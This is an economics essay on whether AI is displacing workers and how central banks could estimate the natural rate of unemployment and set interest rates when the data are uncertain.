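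Hiring had been weak for some time, but layoffs were low too. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Barr (2026) described this combination of near-zero job creation and a low firing rate as a delicate balance. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin *AI and the global economy*, see the same pattern in several countries and link it to firms waiting to learn what AI can do for them. If they are right, AI could freeze hiring before it takes over much work, and hiring would partly recover once firms had made up their minds.

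### Unemployment in a shrinking labour force

Over the year to November, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. The labour force, which counts people who have a job or are looking for one, shrank by 1 million over the same period, according to Rainey. Employment therefore fell slightly, so the whole drop in unemployment came from the smaller labour force. If employment had fallen as it did but the labour force had not shrunk, the unemployment rate would have stayed at about 4.5 percent.

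An economist whom Carbonaro quotes puts the low need for new jobs down to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. The number of new jobs that keeps the unemployment rate steady is called break-even job growth:

break-even jobs = (1 − unemployment rate) × growth of the labour force

The table applies this to a labour force of 172.5 million with 4 percent unemployment. The last column shows the unemployment rate after a year with no change in the number of jobs.

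| Monthly change in the labour force | Break-even jobs a month | Unemployment after a year of no job growth |
|---|---|---|
| +150,000 | 144,000 | 5.0% |
| +50,000 | 48,000 | 4.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| −83,000 (the past year's pace) | −80,000 | 3.4% |

*'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists now put break-even job growth, the monthly gain needed to keep the unemployment rate steady, near zero. At the past year's pace it would be negative, and AI could eliminate 80,000 jobs a month without raising the unemployment rate. Lower immigration can also produce a false alarm, because payroll growth slows when there are few new workers to hire, just as it would if AI had reduced the demand for labour.

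Some people may also have left the labour force because they could not find work. They no longer count as unemployed, so part of what looks like a change in labour supply may be due to weak demand for workers.

Wage growth helps to separate the two. When workers become scarce, employers should have to raise wages faster. But average hourly earnings rose by only 3.0 percent over the year, the slowest pace since May 2021, while consumer prices rose by about 3.7 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the "awesomely strong" reading. The simplest explanation is that demand for labour has weakened by about as much as supply, though wages respond with a lag and changes in the mix of jobs also affect the average.

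Workers' share of national income is also falling, judging by these figures. Real hourly pay fell by about 0.7 percent while output per hour rose by about 2 percent, so workers' share fell by 2 to 3 percent, or roughly 1.5 percentage points if they began with a little over half of all income. This estimate is approximate because real pay is adjusted for consumer prices, which differ from the prices firms receive for their output. We would expect the share to fall if software were replacing workers, but any weakness in their bargaining position would have the same effect.

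### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI were displacing workers, the losses should be largest in the jobs it can do. The simplest test doesn't show this pattern. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out anyone who has never worked.

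*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies employed people instead, using records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much a language model could speed up their tasks and divides them into five groups. The table shows the change in each group's employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

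| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35–40 | +11% |
| Ages 22–25 | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young people's employment in exposed jobs is now 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. This headline result comes from the last two rows, where employment is 0.89 times its old level in exposed jobs and 1.10 times in less exposed jobs, a ratio of 0.81. The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

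Firms have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people and have not cut base pay. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates.

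They call their results descriptive and point out three weaknesses. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for education, which could mean that the market for graduates is weak for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI affects graduate jobs most. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

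In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) checked the finding against public data. Their main source is government employment records by industry, which they use to compare late 2025 with a base year that ended in September 2022. The figures are changes in the logarithm of employment, so −0.143 is a fall of about 13 percent. The figure for older workers in other industries can be calculated from the others.

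| Age group | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.047 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.178. By this measure, exposed employment fell about 16 percent relative to the level implied by the other three groups. Meng and Chen get a similar estimate, −0.127, when they use national employment totals from a household survey. When they give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimate shrinks to −0.020 and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

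Their historical comparison matters more for a central bank. In the same industries, they found gaps of −0.168 and −0.193 around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. Young people in these jobs seem to suffer whenever hiring is weak. But older workers' employment in exposed industries also fell in those episodes, whereas it has probably risen slightly this time. The United States has also not had a recession since 2022, and the recent gap is unusually large compared with other periods without one.

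Other estimates fall in the same range. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* cites work by Tucker that found a 12.4 percent decline among 22-to-24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Studies that observe which firms use AI disagree. One found that American adopters hired fewer junior staff, while a Danish one found no extra decline in workplaces that encouraged the use of AI. A Brookings review concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. The gap is fairly well established, but the case that AI caused it is much weaker.

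### Did the damage start before ChatGPT?

People looking for AI's effect on employment most often cite programmers. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026), speaking as a Federal Reserve governor, said that demand for workers had fallen most notably in coding, where AI has made great progress. Coding also has the most competing explanations. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, note that job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022, after a pandemic hiring boom. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. A tax change the same year required firms to deduct software development costs over five years, so a firm that spent $5 million on developers could deduct at most $1 million in the first year.

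To find when the deterioration began, Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They divided the number of claimants from each broad occupation in each state by employment in that occupation, which approximates a worker's risk of being on unemployment benefit. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. The difference began to narrow sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and in some later quarters it disappeared. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off.

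They also ran break tests on the monthly series for each exposure group, estimating the break dates from the data instead of choosing them in advance. In most occupations and states, they saw no distinct break when ChatGPT appeared. A Chow test, which requires a date chosen in advance, could easily have misled them. If a series rises in early 2022 and stays high, its average after November 2022 is well above its earlier average, so the test may find a significant break in November even though nothing changed that month.

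Their regressions had a similar problem. When they left out interest rates, exposure to AI had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, this effect was no longer significant and added almost nothing to the fit.

This is good evidence against dating the damage to ChatGPT's release, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect since. Firms adopted AI gradually, and a gradual change need not produce a break at any particular date. Early 2022 was also a low point for unemployment after the pandemic, so some of the rise was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and young workers' employment has since fallen below it.

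The two studies also measure different things. The payroll study finds that firms are failing to hire, whereas unemployment insurance covers people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never got a first job usually cannot claim it. Frank and colleagues tried to fill this gap with more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the shortfall again began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates also got fewer well-paid jobs, which suggests a poor market for graduates in general.

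If high interest rates were the main cause, exposed occupations should have started to recover as rates fell. By August 2026 the policy rate was well below its peak of more than 5 percent, but the payroll gap had widened until at least June 2026. This suggests that interest rates are not the whole explanation for young workers. The claims data end in October 2025, too early to show whether the same is true of job losses.

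### Two break tests on Canadian unemployment

Break tests can give conflicting results on whether a series has changed at all. In a study of inflation forecasting, Agyekum applied two tests to monthly Canadian unemployment from January 2012 to April 2026. The first, PELT, finds the dates that best divide the series into internally similar stretches, with a fixed penalty for each added break. It placed breaks in May 2017 and January 2024. The second, a CUSUM test, found no sign of instability (p = 0.667).

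The CUSUM test had little chance of detecting a moderate shift. It used the errors of a model that forecasts each month's unemployment rate mainly from the previous month's. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 times last month's rate plus 0.1 times the long-run average. If that average rises from 6 to 7 percent but the model still uses 6, the forecast is too low by only 0.1 percentage points each month. Errors that small are hard to detect alongside the much larger ones from the pandemic, when Canadian unemployment reached 14.3 percent.

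With PELT, by contrast, the number of breaks depends on the penalty the analyst chooses, and the method gives no probability that a break is real. The data were also not seasonally adjusted, and Canadian unemployment usually rises in January, so the exact date of the break is not very reliable. Agyekum considers the PELT results more informative but warns against relying on the precision of either method.

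Even a real break in January 2024 would be weak evidence of an AI effect. PELT detected a break in inflation in the same month, and high interest rates would both weaken hiring and lower inflation. The date is also close to the latest that a standard break test could have considered, because only 16 percent of the sample comes after it.

### Comparing countries

Canada is one of many countries where unemployment rose after 2023. Aldasoro and colleagues used an index of how well prepared countries were for AI in 2023 to divide them into two groups. By 2025, unemployment had typically risen by 0.75 percentage points in the better prepared group and was flat in the other.

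The index measures the conditions for using AI, such as digital infrastructure and skills, not how much firms use it. High scores go mostly to rich countries, which differ from the rest in many ways that affect unemployment. If their labour markets were unusually tight in 2023, unemployment would have risen as they returned to normal. Immigration also complicates the comparison, for the same reason it distorted the Sahm rule in 2024. A fairer comparison would match countries on 2023 unemployment, interest rates and labour force growth.

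The end date also matters. American unemployment was 4.5 percent in November 2025, about when the comparison ends, and has since fallen by half a percentage point while firms have used more AI. The fall came from a smaller labour force, so it doesn't show that AI is harmless, but the earlier rise is no better evidence that AI displaced workers.

Comparisons within countries avoid some of these problems. The BIS bulletin finds that from late 2023 to late 2025, employment in American sectors with high AI exposure grew by about 0.8 percentage points less than in sectors with low exposure. However, it measures exposure by the share of data scientists on staff, and that share is high at many of the technology businesses that over-hired during the pandemic.

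National figures cannot show whether losses fall on exposed occupations, so *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) splits each country's employment into nine broad occupations and tests whether the exposed ones grew more slowly where an index of AI hiring was higher. They did under all five measures of exposure, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and a more cautious test gave a p-value of 0.16. Over the whole period, employment grew fastest in the most exposed occupations. A modest effect of AI could be present in such data but would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between occupations.

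### What officials conclude about u*

None of this has clearly changed official estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, u*. In February 2026, Barr said the American unemployment rate of 4.3 percent was broadly consistent with what many people estimate to be its long-run level. The consensus he described was close to Fed officials' median estimate of 4.1 percent in June 2020, before generative AI.

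Barr said that if AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of work, u* could rise, leaving unemployment higher even in a healthy economy, and that policymakers might find it hard to recognise this in real time. His base case is a painful but fairly short disruption, after which new jobs appear. Cook argued that in a productivity boom, unemployment could rise without any increase in slack, and lower interest rates might then add to inflation without putting people back to work. Neither gave a revised figure for u*, and the BIS bulletin says only that the AI boom may alter it.

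The evidence on young workers would not justify a large revision to estimates of u*. If exposed jobs held by 22-to-25-year-olds would normally make up 3 percent of employment, a 19 percent shortfall in those jobs is less than 0.6 percent of all jobs. Even if everyone affected stayed unemployed permanently, u* would rise by about half a percentage point, roughly the margin of error on a good estimate. The true effect must be smaller, because some of those affected have found other work.

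In *AI Paradox*, Bank of Canada staff Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026) expect AI to leave u* unchanged or lower in the long run, though unemployment may rise during the transition. (The paper does not represent the Bank's own view.) They also describe how the transition could make a Phillips curve misleading. Growing industries raise wages and prices to attract workers, but shrinking industries rarely cut theirs, so average inflation rises while many people are out of work. A filter would then raise its estimate of the NAIRU, even if u* eventually ended up no higher than before.

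They propose four indicators for telling structural change from a cyclical downturn. The table compares the signs they would expect from structural change with the evidence so far.

| Indicator | Sign of structural change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who is unemployed | Long spells, concentrated in certain occupations | Similar rises in the most and least exposed occupations |
| Hiring and separations | More separations in exposed sectors, healthy hiring elsewhere | Fewer young people hired into exposed jobs, few layoffs |
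| Beveridge curve | High vacancies alongside high unemployment | American unemployment is low |
| Wages and prices | Inflation concentrated in industries that benefit from AI | US export prices have risen sharply for AI-related goods but little for others |

Only the last row fits structural change, and the boom in data-centre construction alone could explain it. But the second indicator may miss structural change caused by AI. If AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners, separations need not rise, and Brault and colleagues would interpret weak hiring with few separations as a cyclical downturn. A central bank that relied on this indicator could then cut interest rates to revive entry-level jobs that firms no longer need.

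Wages and prices currently imply different estimates of u* as well. Wage growth has slowed while unemployment has fallen, which would lower the estimate from a model based on wages. Consumer prices are rising by well over 3 percent a year, which would raise the estimate from a model based on prices, unless tariffs and energy costs accounted for enough of that inflation in the model.

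## A rapid fall in labour demand, run through the standard tools

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI begins to displace workers much faster than it has so far, and American unemployment rises from 4 to 7 percent in two years. Inflation starts at 2 percent, and each percentage point of slack lowers it by 0.2 points a year. A central bank would have to decide how much of the extra unemployment was slack and how much was a rise in the natural rate, u*.

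### Two explanations for the same figures

In World A, the rise in unemployment is an ordinary slump. u* stays at 4 percent, so slack reaches 3 points, and by the end of the second year inflation is falling by 0.6 points a year.

In World B, AI has displaced people whose skills employers no longer want, and u* has risen to 6 percent. Slack is only 1 point, which lowers inflation by 0.2 points a year. But AI also cuts firms' costs, and competition makes them pass on enough of the saving to lower inflation by another 0.4 points. In total, inflation again falls by 0.6 points a year.

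Each point added to u* removes 0.2 points of downward pressure on inflation, but cost savings can replace that pressure as it disappears. If both changes build up gradually, inflation is the same in both worlds in every quarter and reaches 1.4 percent after two years.

A Kalman filter that uses only unemployment and inflation could not tell them apart. If it started World B with an estimate of 4 percent, it would forecast inflation correctly apart from noise, so the estimate would stay at 4. A higher gain or a longer sample would not help, because there would be no systematic error to correct.

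With r* at 2 percent, inflation at 1.4 percent and unemployment at 7 percent, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 0.1 percent if u* is 4 percent (World A) and 2.1 percent if u* is 6 percent (World B). A central bank that mistook World B for World A would set its rate two percentage points too low.

Inflation matches the filter's forecast exactly only if cost savings are a particular size, but the filter can also go wrong at other sizes. With no savings, inflation would fall by 0.2 points a year, compared with the filter's forecast of a 0.6-point fall. That 0.4-point error over a whole year is smaller than the ordinary noise in a single quarter's inflation, which is about 0.7 points. With savings of a full point, inflation would fall faster than forecast, and the filter would lower its estimate of u* while the true rate was rising.

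The slope of 0.2 could also change. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, describes effects in both directions. Software that lets firms change prices more often would make inflation respond more to costs, while pricing algorithms that follow competitors' prices would make it respond less. If inflation is falling by 0.6 points a year and there are no cost savings, slack is 6 points with a slope of 0.1 and 2 points with a slope of 0.3.

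### What other data would show

The table gives calculated values for some other indicators. It assumes a constant labour force and an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year, all from higher output per worker. In World A, each point of slack lowers output by 2 percent relative to potential, the usual rule of thumb. In World B, AI lets firms keep output growing at its normal rate with fewer people. Pay growth starts at 4 percent and responds to slack as inflation does. The figures for growth in output and output per worker are annual averages over the two years, and the others are for the end of the second year.

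| Indicator | Before the change | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Inflation | 2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Output growth | 2% | −1.1% | 2% |
| Growth in output per worker | 2% | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Vacancy rate | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Pay growth | 4% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Workers' share of income | 55% | 56.7% | 53.4% |

A central bank could tell the two worlds apart fastest by looking at output, because annual growth differs by about 3 percentage points between them. If quarterly growth typically varies by 2 points around its average, a central bank that started with even odds would usually reach ten-to-one odds in favour of the right world after two quarters of data. But early GDP figures can be badly wrong, as they were in 1975. A productivity J-curve would also lower measured output while firms retrained their staff, making World B look more like World A.

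Output per worker is noisier, so with quarterly noise of 3 points it would take a little over four quarters to reach the same odds. The measure could also make World A look like World B, because it can rise in a slump if firms cut staff faster than production or if low-paid workers lose their jobs first, as they did in 2020.

Vacancies fall in both worlds, so they are much less useful for telling the two apart than they seem. The figures in the table come from Figura and Waller's formula for the Beveridge curve. They assume that the separation rate rises by a quarter in World A and that matching efficiency falls by 26 percent in World B, enough to raise u* to 6 percent at the original vacancy rate. But if separations in World A rose by half, as they did in 2007–09, the formula would give a vacancy rate of 3.5 percent, higher than in World B. If AI mainly removed entry-level vacancies and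 left matching unchanged, World B would look like an ordinary move down the old curve.

Aldasoro and colleagues find a steeper relationship between vacancies and unemployment in economies that are better prepared for AI, and suggest that workers' skills match the new jobs less well there. But the relationship is steep wherever vacancies are plentiful, as they were in many rich countries after the pandemic, so the steeper slope is weak evidence of mismatch.

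Pay growth differs by only 0.4 points after two years. Average pay could also mislead, because it rises when beginners lose their jobs or are never hired. Growth in unit labour costs, calculated as pay growth minus growth in output per worker, differs much more, averaging 3.3 percent a year in World A and 0.3 percent in World B. In the slump, firms keep more staff than they need, so each unit of output costs more to produce. Lenzu recommends using this kind of cost evidence rather than relying only on estimated Phillips curves, but its accuracy depends on the productivity figures.

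Workers' share of income rises in World A, because profits fall before firms have cut pay and staff, and falls in World B, because firms keep much of what they save on labour. The gap between the two worlds is about 1.7 percentage points after one year and more than 3 after two. Money and Banking's *Productivity and employment* also singles out this share, which it says would be several points lower by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. It warns that unemployment and participation may respond too slowly to show which scenario is under way.

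Higher profit margins, like weaker bargaining power, could lower the labour share without machines replacing workers. Lenzu cites evidence that firms use AI mostly in marketing, customer support and other work that brings in revenue. Such uses can raise profits without lowering production costs. Studies that measure productivity by revenue can therefore count higher prices as greater efficiency and overstate how much AI will hold down inflation.

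Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, could fall in both worlds. As hiring recovered, people who had given up looking would return in World A, but many would not in World B. A central bank could see that difference only after a recovery had begun, too late to help it decide how much to stimulate the economy.

### World C: displaced workers leave the labour force

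In World C, the same number of jobs disappear, but displaced workers retire, study or stop looking for work. Suppose that in a labour force of 100 people, 96 have jobs and 4 are unemployed. If three lose their jobs and leave the labour force, 4 of the remaining 97 people are unemployed. Employment has fallen by 3 percent, as in the other two worlds, but the unemployment rate has risen only from 4 to 4.1 percent, so the Sahm rule would not signal a recession.

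Cook has raised this possibility, saying that the labour force "may decline as the economy transitions" (The Standard, *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise*).

The filter would produce a different error in this scenario. Suppose AI's cost savings again lower inflation by 0.4 points a year, but unemployment stays close to 4 percent because many people have stopped looking for work. The Phillips curve predicts almost no change in inflation, so the filter gradually lowers its estimate of u*, which would have to be about 2 percent to explain the whole surprise. A central bank could conclude, as American policymakers did in the late 1990s, that the economy had become able to sustain very low unemployment. That conclusion would be wrong here, and with u* at 2 percent instead of 4, the Taylor rule would give a policy rate two points lower.

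Whether the lower rate would be a mistake depends on why people left. If they would take jobs in a stronger economy, they are hidden slack, and lower rates could help. If employers no longer wanted their skills, extra spending would mostly raise prices. In World C, the central bank therefore faces the same choice between A and B, but without the rise in unemployment that would alert it to the problem.

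The employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 is the best available check. If 80 percent of them had jobs, a 3 percent fall in employment with no change in population would lower the rate to about 77.5 percent. Ageing and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, but they barely change this rate because they reduce the number of people in the age group along with the number of workers. The American figures for November 2026 look a little like World C, though ageing and lower immigration are simpler explanations.

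### Displacement that leaves too little spending

In World B, displacement raises u*, but it can also cause slack by taking income from people who would have spent it. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, call the result an "AI slump". In their model, firms carry out tasks with either labour or capital, and AI increases the share of tasks that capital can do. This share, J, is also capital's share of national income, so workers receive 1 − J. Workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest tenth of the population, save much more of any extra income.

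Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate constant. Investment and capitalists' consumption then turn out not to change, which leaves a simple equation:

output = (1 − J) × output + other spending

Rearranging gives output = other spending ÷ J. In the paper's numerical example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43. If output starts at 100, other spending is 40, so the rise in J reduces output to 40 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 93. If the central bank had maintained full employment instead, output would eventually have risen by 10 percent.

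The model's equations imply that employment ends up about 13 percent lower and output per worker nearly 7 percent higher. Workers' total income falls by almost 12 percent. Each firm automates to cut costs and gain sales, but together they reduce their own customers' incomes.

This is a difficult case for a central bank. Productivity is rising and workers' share of income is falling, as in World B, and AI is the cause. But the model's u* does not change in the long run, so the unemployment is slack, as in World A. A bank that correctly identified AI as the cause but wrongly concluded that the unemployment was structural would keep interest rates too high. Falling output is the main clue that spending is too weak.

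In the example, half of the automation happens in the first year, before firms have built much new capital. Firms need less labour, so they will employ everyone only if real pay falls by about 2 percent. Money wages are slow to fall, so full employment would require prices to rise by about 2 percent. To keep prices stable that year, the central bank would have to let employment fall about 4 percent below normal.

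With a constant real interest rate, employment falls by almost 7 percent in the first year. Only about two-fifths of that fall is slack that the central bank could remove without pushing inflation above its target. Once automation stops and wages have adjusted, full employment is again consistent with stable prices. World B would therefore describe the economy better at first, and World A later.

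The natural rate of interest, r*, changes direction too, rising at first because firms invest to automate, then falling below its starting level because workers have less to spend. If r* started low, the central bank might later be unable to cut its rate far enough, because policy rates cannot go much below zero.

Whether full employment is inflationary depends on how fast productivity rises. When J goes from 0.40 to 0.43, workers' share of output falls by 5 percent. Real pay then has to fall to keep everyone employed, unless output per worker rises by more than 5.3 percent. In this model, Warsh's view that AI will hold inflation down would be right only once productivity had risen by more than that.

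Fornaro and Wolf describe their calibration as highly speculative, and they do not predict a slump. The large fall in output also depends on the central bank being passive. If it followed the Taylor rule, it would cut its rate as unemployment rose, and the slump would be smaller.

### Models in which adoption first creates work

Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan also assume that workers spend all their after-tax pay while capitalists save. But in their model a new technology first raises employment, because firms need extra labour for the retraining and reorganisation behind the J-curve before they can use the technology. They estimated the model on American data from 1984 to 2019.

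In the main experiment, the best available technology improves by 1 percent, and firms raise their investment in training and organisation by about 7 percent. This investment is normally about 5 percent of GDP, so the increase diverts resources worth about 0.35 percent of GDP from measured production. That accounts for most of the early fall in measured TFP. Hours worked rise by 1.4 percent, workers spend their extra pay, and inflation rises before the productivity gains arrive.

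They get a similar result when they treat AI as automation that shifts income towards capital, as Fornaro and Wolf do. The table compares the first effects in the two models.

| Early effect | Fornaro and Wolf, constant real rate | Fornaro and Wolf, full employment maintained | Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, estimated Taylor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment or hours | Fall | No change | Rise |
| Inflation | Falls below target | Rises | Rises |
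| Measured productivity | Rises | Rises slightly | Falls |

The signs differ mainly because of the work that adoption requires. If firms can replace people with capital at once, workers lose income before anything offsets the loss, but firms that must prepare first need more labour for a time. The central bank's response also matters. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, inflation falls when the bank does nothing to support spending and rises when it maintains full employment.

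Expectations can also change whether AI raises or lowers inflation. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, AI tends to raise inflation in standard models because households spend more when they expect higher incomes. The effect is weaker, and may reverse, if productivity grows faster than people expected or if they save more because they fear losing their jobs.

The evidence so far is mixed. In August 2026 the Minneapolis Fed found that AI was already raising some prices, while a reduction in inflation was possible but not yet evident. This fits an early phase of heavy investment. But American hiring has been close to zero, while Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model predicts a rise in hours worked. Most firms that use AI also rent what they need from outside suppliers, so they have less preparation to do themselves.

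Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan support their model with data on loans from large American banks. Since early 2023, credit for investment has grown about 6 percent more for firms in industries that supply the AI boom than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. This suggests that higher rates have not stopped the boom. But these firms supply computing hardware and digital services, so their borrowing is weak evidence of whether other companies are reorganising to use AI.

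The model predicts much the same for firms that adopt AI. If the central bank fights inflation more aggressively, inflation rises by about 0.2 percentage points less and hours worked rise by 0.6 percent instead of 1.4, but firms adopt AI almost as quickly.

They also simulate a bubble. Firms hear that a better technology will arrive in a year and start preparing for it, but it never comes. The firms are left with more intangible capital than they need, so they cut investment and demand less labour. Workers spend less, output falls, and inflation drops below target. This is World A, an ordinary slump, caused here by AI falling short of expectations.

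### When prices move in opposite directions

All of these comparisons use average inflation, which can look stable while prices in different industries diverge. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) models an economy in which one sector adopts AI and the other doesn't. In the model, wages cannot fall in the short run and prices adjust slowly. The paper compares augmentation, in which AI makes each worker more productive, with automation, in which machines take over workers' tasks.

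Augmentation and automation both cause unemployment in the sector that adopts AI. Even under augmentation, firms need fewer people to produce the same output, and prices fall too slowly for extra sales to keep everyone busy. When the two have the same effect on output, restoring full employment takes an interest rate cut of 1.48 percentage points under augmentation and 3.34 points under automation. The cut also raises spending in the other sector, where there was no unemployment, and pushes up prices there.

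Under automation, prices rise in both sectors, so average inflation reflects the cut's effect on prices. Under augmentation, prices fall in the sector that uses AI. If that sector accounts for 40 percent of spending and its prices fall by 3 percent while other prices rise by 2 percent, average inflation is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0. A central bank that watched only the average would miss the price rises in the other sector.

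The model's Phillips curve also bends. While both sectors have idle workers, lower interest rates reduce unemployment with almost no effect on inflation. Once the unaffected sector reaches capacity, further cuts raise prices there. A central bank that assumed a constant slope of 0.2 would therefore overestimate slack in some conditions and underestimate it in others. If it cut rates to see whether inflation responded, it would learn little until the economy reached the bend.

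Prices by industry would help distinguish World A from World B. A general slump should slow price growth in most industries, while AI's cost savings should be largest in the industries that use it most. The model can't show how long such a difference would last, because it assumes wages and prices become fully flexible after the first period.

### Rising costs and fragile share prices

World B assumes that AI lowers costs from the start. Lenzu argues that it could raise them first and create a risk of stagflation, meaning high inflation with a weak economy. Firms' costs depend on what they pay for labour, materials and finance, and on how efficiently they use them. In the first part of the J-curve, firms may become less efficient, which would raise their costs even if demand is weak.

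At the same time, share prices and borrowing depend on productivity gains that have not yet arrived. Lenzu reports that the companies most exposed to building AI infrastructure grew from 6 percent of the S&P 500's value at the end of 2022 to about 16 percent in late 2025. Technology companies used to pay for data centres largely out of profits, but the biggest investors among them sold more than $100 billion of bonds between September and November 2025. Developers often borrow 80 percent of the cost of a data centre and rely on a single tenant's lease to repay the loan.

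Expectations can change abruptly. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published a fictional account of mass unemployment caused by AI, and the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 800 points in one session. A central bank could set off a larger fall by raising interest rates to contain rising costs, but cutting rates to protect share prices could add to inflation.

Stagflation could reverse the error in World B. Suppose a collapse in spending raises unemployment to 7 percent while u* stays at 4, but adoption costs add 0.4 points a year to inflation. Inflation then falls by 0.2 points a year instead of 0.6. A filter that leaves out these costs would gradually raise its estimate of u* towards 6, and the Taylor rule would give a policy rate up to two points too high.

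Lenzu does not estimate how likely this is. The cost increase would also have to be large or prolonged. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's main experiment, measured TFP falls by 0.4 percent, and a one-off cost increase of that size would raise the price level by roughly 0.4 percent. Efficiency would have to keep falling to add 0.4 points to inflation every year. A market crash would weaken spending and lower inflation, as it does in their bubble simulation. Stagflation risk is therefore probably greatest before a crash, while firms are still paying for adoption and investors still expect it to succeed.

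## Setting interest rates when a break cannot be confirmed

The Federal Reserve sets its interest rate eight times a year, usually without knowing whether a recent change in the economy will last. Economists and officials have proposed four ways of coping. The Fed could follow a rule that needs no estimate of u* or r*, wait until the data are clear, act on an early judgement, or collect better evidence.

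### A rule that needs neither u* nor r*

When Staiger, Stock and Watson found in 1997 that the NAIRU could lie anywhere within about three points, they suggested that central banks respond to changes in unemployment instead of its level. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, turned this idea into a difference rule:

change in policy rate = 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × change in unemployment

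Under the rule, if unemployment is steady and inflation is one percentage point above target, the central bank raises its interest rate by 0.35 points each quarter. If inflation is on target and unemployment rises by a tenth of a point from one quarter to the next, it cuts the rate by about 0.6 points that quarter.

If a central bank following the Taylor rule puts u* at 4 percent when the true figure is 5, and never corrects the mistake, inflation settles two points above target. It takes that much extra inflation to offset the bank's response to slack that doesn't exist. Under the difference rule, the policy rate can settle only when unemployment is steady and inflation is on target, whatever u* and r* are. Janet Yellen, a former Fed governor who discussed the paper, thought this was one reason the rule performed well.

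Orphanides and Williams compared several rules in a small estimated model of the American economy. They scored each rule by a loss that combines the variability of inflation, unemployment around u*, and changes in the interest rate, so a lower score is better.

| Errors about u* and r* | Taylor rule | Taylor-type rule tuned for no errors | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
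| Typical if the bank's model is correct | 3.73 | 11.11 | 1.46 |
| Twice as large | 8.85 | 38.94 | 1.46 |
| Three times as large | 17.18 | 85.05 | 1.46 |

Errors twice the typical size are plausible if the bank uses the wrong model. The tuned rule responds almost four times as strongly to estimated slack as the Taylor rule, so it performs very badly when the estimates are wrong. Another version, tuned for typical errors, had a loss of 2.02 with no errors and 2.56 with typical ones. Overestimating the uncertainty therefore does much less harm than underestimating it.

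They also simulated a break that policymakers were slow to notice, in which u* and r* both rose by 1.5 points over two and a half years. Under the Taylor rule, inflation peaked about 3 points above target. Under a more flexible rule designed on the assumption of perfect knowledge, it peaked nearly 7 points above target and was still nearly 3 points above after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first, but the rise was much shorter.

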